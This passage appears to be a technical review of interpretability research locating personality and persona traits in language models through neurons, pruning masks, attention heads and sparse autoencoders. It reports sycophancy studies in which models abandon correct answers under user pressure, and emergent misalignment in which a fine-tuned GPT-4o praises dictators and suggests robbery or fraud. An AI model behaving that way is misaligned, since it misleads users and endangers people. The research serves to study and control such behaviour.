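Suppose neuron 12,975 averages 0.30 on the agreeable prompts and 0.10 on the disagreeable ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 on both. Then the difference s is 0.20 and d is 1.0. If the top 0.5% of neurons in its layer starts at 0.15, the neuron passes both tests, and γ = 0.8 adds 0.16 to its value. A neuron with averages of 0.03 and 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a d of 2, but its difference of 0.02 is below the 0.15 cutoff. A neuron with a difference of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.50 has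 a d of only 0.4, so it fails the test on d.

The s values in a layer form a difference-of-means vector, like a persona vector but computed inside the MLP instead of the residual stream. *DPN-LE* in effect sets 99.5% of this vector's entries to zero and steers with the rest. Each neuron writes to the residual stream through its own output weights, so changing a few dozen neurons adds a vector to the stream. The method may therefore work for the same reason as ordinary steering.

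Unlike the persona-vector procedure, this method records neurons at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so a neuron may be responding to the description of the character the model is about to play. But editing the neurons changes the model's responses, so they do more than represent the prompt.

### Thirty times fewer neurons

The researchers compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B. A judge model scored trait expression from 1 to 5 in each direction, with the scale reversed for the low-trait direction, and the table shows the sum of the two scores, which is at most 10. An unsteered model gets about 6, because a response that scores 4 for extraversion scores 2 for introversion. Fluency is also a sum of two scores. The unedited model got 75.4% right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

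| Average over the Big Five | NPTI | *DPN-LE* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected, high trait | 21,223 | 711 |
| Neurons selected, low trait | 22,140 | 713 |
| Trait score | 9.43 | 9.11 |
| Fluency score | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| GSM8K loss, steering toward high trait | 16.0 points | 10.3 points |
| GSM8K loss, steering toward low trait | 40.8 points | 5.1 points |

*DPN-LE* describes its selection as about 0.5% of neurons, which matches the average of 1,424 neurons changed per edit as a share of the layers it edits. Each edit changes the high-trait and low-trait neurons together, and only in layers 12 to 31 of Llama-3-8B. Those 20 layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 286,720 in total. Across all 32 layers, which have 458,752 neurons, 1,424 is 0.31% and a count of 711 is only 0.15%. If the NPTI counts work the same way, each NPTI edit changes about 43,000 neurons, or 9.5% of the model.

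The researchers chose 0.5% as the cutoff for s, and this choice fixes the result at 71 or 72 neurons per layer for every trait. The Cohen's d test removes almost none of these neurons. On its own, it would select far more. In layer 12, 3,067 neurons (21% of the layer) pass it for agreeableness and 5,799 (40%) pass it for openness. A large part of the layer therefore distinguishes high-trait prompts from low-trait ones, so the small count is a poor measure of how widely the model represents the trait.

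A small set of neurons is enough to shift a trait. With a cutoff of 0.1%, or fewer than 300 neurons in total, the trait score at γ = 1 was still 7.55. It rose to 8.59 with a cutoff of 0.5%, but only to 8.68 with 3%, while fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78.

### What happened to the mathematics

The trait scores and math losses in the table come from different steering strengths. The trait score of 9.11 uses the best strength for each trait and direction, between 0.8 and 1.5. The math tests all used 0.8, where the average trait score is 8.02. Every low-trait direction scored best at a strength of 1.0 or more, so the 5.1-point loss comes from a weaker edit than the one that produced the 9.11.

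For high extraversion, high neuroticism and high openness, 0.8 was also the best strength. Across these three cases, the average math loss was 13.5 points with the smaller set and 19.9 with NPTI, so the smaller set still has a modest advantage.

The losses reported for NPTI are also in dispute. Deng and colleagues tested the same model at the same strength, and their largest loss was 4.1 points, for low openness, where *DPN-LE* reports 66.0. Their average loss was 1.0 points for high traits and 2.6 for low traits, which would make NPTI less harmful than its successor. Different prompts or ways of extracting the answer might explain the gap. For example, a model playing a closed-minded character could solve a problem but add complaints that make its answer harder to extract. Until someone runs both methods under the same published settings, the 40.8 figure is weak evidence that changing large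 sets of neurons destroys mathematical ability.

Editing the smaller set of neurons can harm factual recall more. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, *DPN-LE* lost 6.2 points when steering toward high traits and 8.2 toward low traits, compared with 5.1 and 6.5 for NPTI. A variant that gives less weight to neurons with a smaller d lost less, at 4.0 and 5.9. Editing 30 times fewer neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit is more specific to personality.

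Some of the lost points may come from the trait itself. When Deng and colleagues raised neuroticism, the model became anxious and less confident in its explanations, and its answers got worse. Comparing the edited model with one prompted to act equally neurotic would show how much of the loss comes from acting neurotic. But the *DPN-LE* edits reduced factual recall for all five traits, whether they raised or lowered the trait, and it is hard to see why calm and anxious characters would both recall fewer facts. The selected neurons are evidently not exclusive to personality, or at least changing them affects much else.

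### Would other neurons work as well?

Neither method includes the most important control for localization, which is making the same edit to a different set of neurons. In layer 12, enough neurons pass the d test for agreeableness to fill 42 separate sets of 72. The chosen set has the largest differences in value, so it produces the largest push at a given γ. Another set might produce the same trait with a larger γ.

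A fair comparison would test the 72 chosen neurons against the next 72 in the ranking and 72 random ones, with each set scaled to add a vector of the same length to the residual stream. If the next 72 worked as well as the chosen ones, the trait could be controlled through many sets of neurons and would not be localized to any one of them. If the random neurons also worked as well, the selection method would make no difference. That result is unlikely, because random control vectors barely changed trait scores in the OLMo-3 experiments, but the next 72 might plausibly match the chosen neurons.

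A removal test is missing too. NPTI silences one group of neurons while boosting the opposite group, so the results don't separate the two effects. Researchers could instead hold the chosen neurons at their average values and ask the model to play an extravert. If it still could, the neurons would be sufficient to shift the trait but not necessary for it.

Neurons can also represent a trait as a concept without controlling the model's own behavior. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) gave Llama-3-8B 60 statements from a Big Five questionnaire and asked which trait each one measures. They looked for neurons with higher values on one trait's statements than on all the others, then set these neurons to extreme high or low values. For some traits, this made a probe assign the statement to the target trait more than 80% of the time. The model's answers changed to the target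 trait at most about half the time, and sometimes changed to a third trait.

The effect was weaker even though the edits covered the top 30% of neurons in a layer or in the whole model. The sets for different traits overlapped much less than expected by chance, but this is weak evidence that each trait has its own neurons. The selection method compares each trait with the other four, so a neuron that responds to both extraversion and agreeableness statements scores lower for both. This makes low overlap likely even if traits share neurons.

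Whether a trait looks concentrated also depends on the units researchers examine. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models. The weights of probes trained on raw activations clustered near zero with no large outliers, which alone would suggest that sycophancy has no compact location. Probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder were less accurate, but they had a few large weights and nearly all the rest were close to zero, which alone would suggest that sycophancy is compactly located.

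Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prove that adapting a model to a persona amplifies one direction in its activations. They assume that the adaptation mainly changes a sparse set of rows in an MLP weight matrix, so the proof isn't evidence that real traits are stored this way.

### Different situations, different neurons

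A personality trait should show up across situations, and the same neurons should carry it in each one. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted NPTI's questions into 30 topics, such as money, relationships and sports. They then selected neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B separately for each topic, using the same 10% threshold.

The selected neurons varied considerably with the topic. The researchers represented each topic by the firing rates of its selected neurons and mapped the results with PCA. Within a single trait, the most distant topics were about as far apart as different traits were. Similar topics were close together, so the variation isn't just noise.

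The map uses raw firing rates, not differences between high-trait and low-trait responses. A neuron that fires on words about money would therefore separate the money topic from the others, even if it had nothing to do with how agreeable the model is. The separation may reflect vocabulary like this rather than different neurons for agreeableness about money and agreeableness about sports. It would be more useful to count the neurons that pass the threshold in all 30 topics. Those would be the best candidates for a general trait, and a very small count would be evidence against each trait having a single set of neurons.

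Wei and colleagues also built a steering method that compares a new question with the 30 topics and gives more weight to neurons from the most similar ones. Its average trait score was 9.59, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, and on a new set of 450 questions it scored 9.26 against 9.09. It isn't clear that matching questions to similar topics produced these gains. The researchers trained a classifier to identify each question's topic, and that topic was among the method's two best matches only 6% to 27% of the time, depending on the trait and question set. Guessing would give 7%. The improvement might come mostly from combining neuron sets from many topics.

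Which layers appear to matter most depends on whether one counts neurons or measures their effect. Wei and colleagues found that the selected neurons were densest in the middle and final layers. Deng and colleagues found most of theirs in the deeper layers, but when they edited neurons one layer at a time, the middle layers had the greatest influence on agreeableness and neuroticism. Perhaps many late neurons respond to a tone already determined in earlier layers. Editing five neighboring layers never worked as well as editing all the layers, so the causal effect is also spread across layers.

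The neurons Harada and Hamada identified were most common in layers 6–11 and 16–19, earlier than most of these. That fits the difference in tasks, since a model has to recognize what a statement means before it can write a response in character. The *DPN-LE* counts don't show where neurons are concentrated, because the method selects about the same number in every layer it edits.

### Cutting a model down to one personality

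Instead of adding to a model's activations, researchers can delete weights and see what character remains. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, adapted a technique called pruning, which engineers normally use to make models smaller. They run a small set of texts typical of a persona through the model and give each weight an importance score:

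S = |w| · A

Here |w| is the size of the weight and A is the average size of the activation it multiplies, measured on the persona's texts. For each output of a layer, they keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero. A mask records the decision, with a 1 for each weight they keep and a 0 for each one they cut. The masked layer computes

y = (W ⊙ M)x + b

where ⊙ multiplies each weight in W by the matching entry of the mask M, x is the input and b is a constant. Swapping masks changes the persona without any training.

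Suppose one output has five incoming weights, (0.9, −0.4, 0.2, 1.0, −0.1), and the method keeps two. On introverted texts, the average activations are (1, 3, 2, 0.5, 4), so the scores are 0.9, 1.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, and the mask keeps the first two weights. On extraverted texts, the second activation averages 1.2 and the fourth averages 1. Their scores become 0.48 and 1.0, so this mask keeps the first and fourth weights. The first weight is in both masks because it is large and its input is active for both personas.

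Ye and colleagues calibrated masks for the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, though they acknowledge that Myers-Briggs is not a validated test. With 60% of the weights cut, masks for opposite poles were nearly identical, differing in only 0.75% to 1.34% of their entries. The largest difference was between the introverted and extraverted masks, and differences were slightly larger in MLP layers than in attention layers.

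A contrastive version of the method, for opposing personas, scores each weight by how much its input differs between the two sets of texts, then assigns the weight to one persona or the other. This procedure itself separates the masks, so their separation can't be evidence that the model stores the personas separately.

### How well the subnetworks work

On Llama-2-13B, a questionnaire gave the intended Myers-Briggs type for up to 12 of the 16 masks (75%). With the simple importance score, the success rate fell from 69% when the researchers cut 40% of the weights to 44% when they cut 60%. A second version, which adjusts the score for how much each input varies, reached the 75% rate.

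Results on other tests were mixed. In a multiple-choice test of role-play based on the series *Friends*, the adjusted version chose the line that fit the character 42% of the time, compared with 18% for a prompted model. On questions that offered a power-seeking and a non-power-seeking answer, pruned Llama models chose the target answer 51.5% to 60.5% of the time, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning reached 64% and 69.5% on the two models. Pruning scored up to 96% on a test of identifying hallucinations, though that looks more like a skill than a personality trait.

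Pruning reduced general abilities only slightly. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 37.8% to 36.2% or 36.9%, depending on the pruned version. However, guessing gives 25%, so the unpruned model's score had little room to fall in this setup. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the score fell from 67.5% to 65.3% at worst.

### What a mask locates

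Ye and colleagues conclude that personas are already present in a model's weights and that pruning uncovers them. This must be true in one sense, because their method adds no weights. But a mask that keeps 40% of a 13-billion-parameter model still leaves about 5 billion weights, most of which support grammar, facts and everything else the model needs to answer a questionnaire. Finding a subnetwork that can still express introversion is a much weaker result than finding where introversion is located in the model.

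Pruning could also make a model introverted either by preserving components that produce introversion or by damaging whatever normally makes the model outgoing. The surviving weights would be the trait's location only in the first case.

In one experiment, the unpruned Llama-3-8B tested as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging), and a mask that removed some of its weights changed the result to INFP, with introverted and perceiving replacing extraverted and judging. The researchers then restored the missing weights in one matrix at a time. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer made little difference. Restoring one early MLP matrix changed the count of perceiving to judging answers from 15–4 to 6–13 and reduced the introverted lead from 12–2 to 9–5.

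Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the subnetwork is a real causal pathway. The experiment does show that pruning this particular matrix matters. But the INFP pattern weakened after the restoration even though every weight the mask had kept was still in place. The pattern therefore depended on the absence of other weights, which fits the damage explanation at least as well and doesn't show that the kept weights already contained a separate INFP personality.

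The activations also suggest that the masks share a large effect. In layer 25 of the 13-billion-parameter model, activations under the INFJ and INFP masks had a cosine similarity of 0.97, while activations under the INFJ mask and in the unpruned model had a similarity of only 0.44. INFJ and INFP are neighboring types, and the researchers chose the pair to illustrate a failed switch, so other pairs may differ more. Still, most of the change here seems to come from pruning itself, much as fine-tuning on any trait moved the activations along a shared axis.

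The overlap between masks is also hard to interpret. Researchers often measure it with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. For the introverted and extraverted masks, a difference of 1.34% with 40% of weights kept implies an index of about 0.97. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, which Ye and colleagues chose because they are similar, the index was 0.40 with the simple score and 0.24 with the adjusted one. The opposite traits overlap more than the similar ones, so the calibration texts and the details of the method probably affect overlap more than psychological similarity does.

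Two controls would help. The first is to prune the same share of weights using a mask calibrated on neutral text, which would show how much personality changes when pruning does not target a persona. The second is to delete weights only from the roughly 1% on which the introverted and extraverted masks disagree, leaving the rest of the model intact. The weights that only the extraverted mask keeps would be a far better candidate for the trait's location than either mask if deleting them made the model introverted and deleting an equal number of random weights did not.

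## Attention heads that carry persona and style

The most specific claim to have localized a model's personality comes from *Steering at the Source*, which traces persona and style to three attention heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. Those models have 784 and 1,024 heads, so persona would sit in less than half a percent of them. Unlike the neuron studies, the paper also tests what the model loses without those heads.

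### Finding the layer and the heads

The search starts from persona vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate, and a defeatist one called "loser". Researchers usually compute these vectors from the residual stream. For this search, the researchers also computed them separately from the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP, which shows what each part adds to the stream.

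They then compared the vectors at different depths. In Qwen, the persona direction drifted slowly through the early layers, turned sharply when attention in layer 20 added its output, and hardly changed after that. In Llama, the turn came at layer 14. To check whether these turns reflected a general change in how the models process text, they repeated the comparison with average activations on 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no sharp turn at layer 14, and Qwen showed only a weaker one at layer 20.

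Steering under a neutral prompt, by adding persona vectors to the attention or MLP output of a single layer, raised trait scores substantially only at the same attention layers. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which steering worked best at layer 19.

An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so its persona vector v is also a sum, with one part vᵢ from each head. To get vᵢ, the researchers subtract the head's mean output on neutral responses from its mean output on trait-expressing ones, then multiply by the weights through which the head writes to the residual stream. The head's contribution score is the dot product

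sᵢ = vᵢ · v

The scores in a layer add up to v · v, the squared length of v, so each score is a share of that total. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Then v is (4, 0), and the scores are 12, 8 and −4, which add up to 16. The negative score means that the third head weakens the persona.

In Qwen's layer 20, heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest for all six personas, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Ranking by cosine similarity picked out the same heads, so large outputs alone don't explain their scores. Each Llama layer has 32 heads, but the paper's lists include both a head 0 and a head 32, so anyone reusing the Llama heads would need to check the numbering.

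### Steering the heads directly

The researchers compared five places to steer: the residual stream after attention, the residual stream after the MLP, the whole attention output, the three heads, and those three plus the heads that push against the persona. They scored each place by the highest average trait level it reached while coherence stayed at 80 or above. The table shows the results of adding the persona vector under a neutral prompt.

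| Persona | Qwen: three heads | Qwen: best other place | Llama: three heads | Llama: best other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 60.7 | 41.1 | 66.5 | 42.4 |
| Passionate | 94.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 92.4 |
| Loser | 50.7 | 43.1 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| Sycophantic | 49.3 | 45.6 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Hallucinating | 69.0 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Evil | 18.2 | 25.8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |

They also ran the reverse test, turning each persona on with a prompt and then subtracting the vector. In this test, the three heads came first or tied for first for every persona in both models. Across both tests, the three heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, the three heads were 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19, so even in this model the heads were not the same for all six personas.

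All four losses came from adding a harmful persona. Steering the heads toward harmful personas sometimes also reduced factual knowledge and instruction following more than steering the residual stream did. The researchers conclude that harmful responses involve more than style and draw on circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning.

These results are weaker evidence about location than they appear. In both models, a head's output passes through a fixed weight matrix into the residual stream, so adding a constant to the output always adds the same vector to the stream. Adding that vector directly after attention, without changing the heads, would produce identical text. The comparison therefore shows that the three heads supply a cleaner steering vector than the full layer does, but it doesn't show that the persona normally depends on them.

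The researchers also steered single heads and found that those with higher contribution scores tended to raise the trait more. This is partly a result of the arithmetic, because steering head i at strength α adds αvᵢ to the stream, which moves the activation along the layer's persona vector by αsᵢ/‖v‖. In the example above, at α = 1, the first head moves it by 3 and the second by 2. A fairer test would scale every head's vector to the same length.

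### What happens when the heads are missing

The researchers turned each persona on with a system prompt and set the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero, starting with layer 20, then adding layer 15 and then layer 19. Trait scores in Qwen fell sharply. The scores barely changed when the researchers instead zeroed random heads or the high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect. Results in Llama were similar.

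This is the best evidence so far from a removal experiment for a small set of components, but the experiment removed more than three heads. The paper plots the decline step by step but gives no number for the share due to layer 20 alone. The sharp overall decline is therefore evidence for a group of heads spread over three layers, and the claim about "only three heads" is supported mainly by the steering results.

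The later steps may have weakened Qwen's instruction following as well as its persona. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, held up after the heads in layers 20 and 15 were removed, but apparently fell once those in layer 19 were removed too. The persona came from an instruction, so a model that follows instructions less well will also play the persona less well. Llama's score held up throughout.

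Coherence and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed stable in both models. The coherence result matters more, because a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that a model still writes normally. Elsewhere in the same paper, steering reduced Qwen's text to gibberish but changed its MMLU score by less than half a percent for five of the six personas.

Random heads are also a weak control if they usually write less to the residual stream than the selected heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies heads shared by sycophancy and lying, uses a stricter control by comparing the selected heads with random heads whose output weights have the same norm. If the selected heads still matter more, the size of their outputs can't fully explain the difference.

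### Less concentration in other models

The pattern was less clear in two larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, the persona direction turned sharply at several depths, and steering the attention output worked well in layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP weights, the direction had no sharp turn, and steering worked best at layers 27, 32 or 39, depending on the trait. In both models, a few heads within these layers still had high contribution scores. Steering heads 10 and 22 in Qwen3 raised trait scores, but the size of the effect did not closely follow the heads' contribution scores.

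The researchers suggest that larger models can spread a function over more layers. These two models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so either size or architecture might be the reason. Comparing small and large models from one family would separate the two explanations.

The sycophancy-lying study also relies less on individual heads as models grow. It patches heads one at a time in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but as a group in models of 32 billion or more. At the largest scale, it treats the encoding as distributed and bases its causal claim on removing a direction and tracing paths between components. A three-head result in a 7-billion-parameter model therefore may not carry over to a much larger one.

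### Heads involved in sycophancy

Sycophancy is easier to study at the level of heads than most traits, because researchers can count how often a model abandons a correct answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions and then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained probes to distinguish conversations where the model gave in from those where it kept its correct answer.

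Probes on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and probes on its MLPs reached 97.3% around layer 10. Only a sparse subset of attention heads, in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. In each contrasting pair, one conversation ends with an apology and the other with the model standing firm. A probe that reads activations during the reply could succeed by detecting the apology, so accuracy alone doesn't show where the decision to give in happens.

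Steering along the probe directions is better evidence. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that each model reversed when challenged.

| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |

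Only steering the heads clearly beat steering along random directions. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the size, steering the heads would have cut Gemma's reversals from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama's would have fallen from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, a much stronger result. On MMLU questions, the same steering lowered the reversal rate by 7.6 percentage points in Gemma and 5.1 in Llama, where an instruction to stay truthful worked about as well. On another question set, it lowered the rate by 0.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 in Llama.

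Genadi and colleagues also compared the 32 heads in Gemma with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest. The first group attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apologetic phrases, while the second spread its attention over the whole conversation. This suggests that the first group carries information about the disagreement to the position where the model writes its next answer.

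Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, object that studies of this kind rarely separate heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that output the answer the model has reached. They separated the two with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Llama 3.1 8B answered a four-choice science question correctly in the first run, but switched to the user's answer in the second, when the user added an opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". If copying a head's output from the first run into the second restores the correct answer, that head helped cause the switch.

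They measured the recovery with

r = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer. Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. If patching one head raises it from −2 to 1, then r is 3/6, so the head accounts for half of the shift.

A third run contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two answers, so the model had to output a different letter to be correct. Patching heads from layer 17 onward had an effect both in this run and in the one with the opinion (correlation 0.85), which identifies them as general answer heads. Several heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Probes on these heads could detect the user's answer, but could detect the correct answer only weakly, if at all.

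Ablating a small number of these early heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. In Llama, eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the questions had no letter choices, and eight also stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". These heads evidently carry the content of an opinion, not only a letter or word.

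When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap dropped to four of ten. The heads specific to this kind of pushback appeared to suppress the model's original answer. So even sycophantic agreement on factual questions uses different heads depending on how the user applies pressure.

Removing the early heads that deliver the user's opinion would stop Llama from agreeing with it even if the disposition to agree came from entirely different weights, because the opinion would never reach the place where the model chooses its answer. So this wouldn't show that Llama's sycophancy is located in those heads. Researchers could check by removing the heads and asking the model what the user believes. If it could no longer answer, the heads would carry opinions in general.

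### Attention shifts that do nothing

Attention patterns can also mislead. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma 2 9B to play three personas who agree with others for different reasons: to keep relations warm, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. The model responded to 948 situations. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. All three personas accepted the praise and kept quiet about the doubts, while a balanced persona raised them politely.

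Head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention more than any other head when the model played these personas, but removing it barely changed the model's output. Jain and colleagues conclude that a state already present in the residual stream causes the shift in attention. Head 7 in layer 30 was not unusual on any of their six measures of attention and output, but in the removal tests it was the most specific to sycophancy of the 96 heads they examined.

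A head's output is an average of value vectors weighted by attention, so a large shift in attention changes the output very little when the vectors are similar. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors (2, 1) and (2, 1.1). If the head moves from giving the first token 90% of its attention to giving the second 90%, its output changes only from (2, 1.01) to (2, 1.09). Even a larger change in the head's output would not affect the model's output if later layers did not use it.

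Head 10 in layer 22 looks more like a relay, because the share of its attention on the persona description was 0.22 to 0.23 higher for each of the three personas than for the balanced persona. But the three descriptions are roughly three times as long as the balanced persona's, so the share could have risen just because there was more text to attend to. Using descriptions of equal length would rule this out.

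Removing heads showed some specialization for warm agreement, but no head was selective for flattery or conflict avoidance. For 26 of the 96 heads, removal disrupted warm agreement at least one and a half times as much as the other two modes. This may be partly because the model's predictions are easier to disturb in the warm mode. Removing any of the six layer-22 heads for which the paper lists full results affected that mode most.

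Flattery had the most compact representation as a set of directions, even though no head is dedicated to it. Adding eight directions to the activations of the balanced persona reproduced about 98% of the change that the flattery prompt produced, averaged over situations.

### How backup components hide a head's role

A trait can persist after the removal of a head it normally depends on if a second head responds to the missing output by supplying the same information. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work on this kind of self-repair and interpret some of their own results as examples of it.

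Researchers can look for backup heads by removing heads one at a time and then together. Jain and colleagues measured the disruption with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and increases as they move apart. For small changes in the probabilities, it grows roughly with the square of the change. The table shows three simple cases in which two heads, A and B, affect one quantity and the disruption is the square of the change in that quantity.

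| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of the two | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B each add 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A adds 3 and B subtracts 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| A adds 3, and B adds 3 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Only the last row describes a backup, where removing both heads together does far more damage than the single removals suggest. If two heads work independently, the joint effect can't exceed twice the sum of their separate effects, as the first row shows.

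The paper labels heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 as mutual backups because removing both caused a disruption of 0.004, while the single removals added up to 0.019. But at least one of the heads must then have done more damage when removed alone than when both were removed. This matches the second row, where the heads oppose each other. Removing heads 9 and 3 in the same layer together caused a disruption of 0.032, while the single removals added up to 0.018. The paper calls this synergy, but the ratio is below two, so heads that independently push the same way could produce it. None of the reported pairs clearly shows the pattern expected of backups.

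A sharp drop after ablation, as in *Steering at the Source*, shows that the rest of the network did not make up for the loss. A flat result is harder to interpret, because the head might be irrelevant, have a backup, or contribute too little to notice. In Gemma 2, removing the ten most important heads together caused only 1.6% to 4.4% of the disruption caused by removing a full layer's output, so most of the effect seems to come from elsewhere.

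### Does a head store a character or relay it?

Attention heads move information between positions in a text, so a head could support a persona in two ways. Its weights could store part of the persona, or it could relay a description from earlier in the conversation. The removal tests in *Steering at the Source* can't distinguish between these possibilities because they used system prompts that spell out the persona. One prompt for the evil persona, for example, includes an instruction to focus responses on harming people. Removing the heads that relay this instruction would make the model act as though it had never received it.

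The steering tests used neutral prompts, which contained no persona description to relay. The researchers instead added the persona signal themselves. Their success shows that later layers can turn this signal into style, but not where the signal comes from when nobody adds it.

The evidence from sycophancy favors relaying, at least for opinions. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment with Qwen suggests the same for personas, since editing what the model had stored for its own earlier tokens changed how it described itself. Jain and colleagues found that probes could distinguish their three modes with 96.7% accuracy when the situation, rather than a persona prompt, induced them. The modes therefore don't require an explicit description, though the information still came from the text.

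A head could also do some of both, reading an instruction such as "use clinical, impersonal diction" from the prompt and using its weights to convert it into a general direction for a dry style. This would fit the finding that the same three heads contribute to personas as different as passionate and defeatist.

Researchers can trace how attention heads carry a prompted persona by changing as little of the prompt as possible. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses system prompts for Llama 3.2 1B that differ by a single identity token. Any difference between two runs must then start at that token, and patching can show which heads carry it forward.

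Testing whether heads store a character requires a model that shows the character without being prompted, such as the character-trained models from *Open Character Training*. For example, researchers could compare a version trained to be sarcastic with the original model prompted to be sarcastic. They would identify and ablate the high-scoring heads in each version, and ablate an equal number of random heads of matched norm as a control. If sarcasm disappeared only in the prompted version, the heads would be relaying the prompt, but if it disappeared in both, the trained character would also depend on its high-scoring heads.

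Even then, the heads might only be copying the tone of a sarcastic sentence the trained model has already written. The researchers should therefore score the opening words of the reply separately, before the text contains any sarcasm to copy.

Researchers could go further by restoring the original weights of the high-scoring heads in the sarcastic model and leaving everything else as trained. If the sarcasm went away, training had stored something essential to it in those heads. If the sarcasm stayed, even though ablating the heads had removed it, the heads would be passing on a character that other weights produce. Copying the trained heads into the original model would test whether these few heads are enough to create the character, which is the strongest version of the claim.

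## Sparse features and fine-tuning that changes the whole persona

Fine-tuning a character into a model gives a cleaner test of where personality is located than prompting does, because the conversation contains no description of the character for attention heads to relay. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves harmfully in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how such a model praises dictators and recommends crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. The effect largely disappears if the training data presents the same flawed code as material for a security course.

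Researchers have compared models before and after fine-tuning that changes the whole persona, often using the features of a sparse autoencoder. These comparisons locate the change in directions at one layer, not in particular heads or neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the activation vector h at one layer. An encoder gives each feature in the dictionary an activation fᵢ that is zero or positive. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its activation and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

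ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions, each of length 1, to make this loss small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common alternative drops the second term and keeps only the k largest activations for each token. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used this version with k = 64. Its SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, over 136 billion tokens.

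Suppose an activation vector is (1.8, 2.4), and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for sarcasm and (0, 1) for advice. The SAE must use both features to reconstruct the vector, with activations of 1.8 and 2.4. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8) for sarcastic advice, that feature alone gives the same vector with an activation of 3. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower loss because its total activation is 3 rather than 4.2. So whether a model appears to have a feature for sarcastic advice depends partly on whether the dictionary is large enough to include one.

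The loss doesn't refer to concepts such as sarcasm, so researchers have to work out what each feature stands for after training. They read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model describe those texts. They also check which tokens the feature's direction makes more likely and what the model writes when they steer with it.

### How OpenAI ranked the features

Wang and colleagues showed that training data other than bad code can also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set of answers made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

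They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers. For each feature, they calculated the change in average activation:

Δᵢ = mean fᵢ (after fine-tuning) − mean fᵢ (before)

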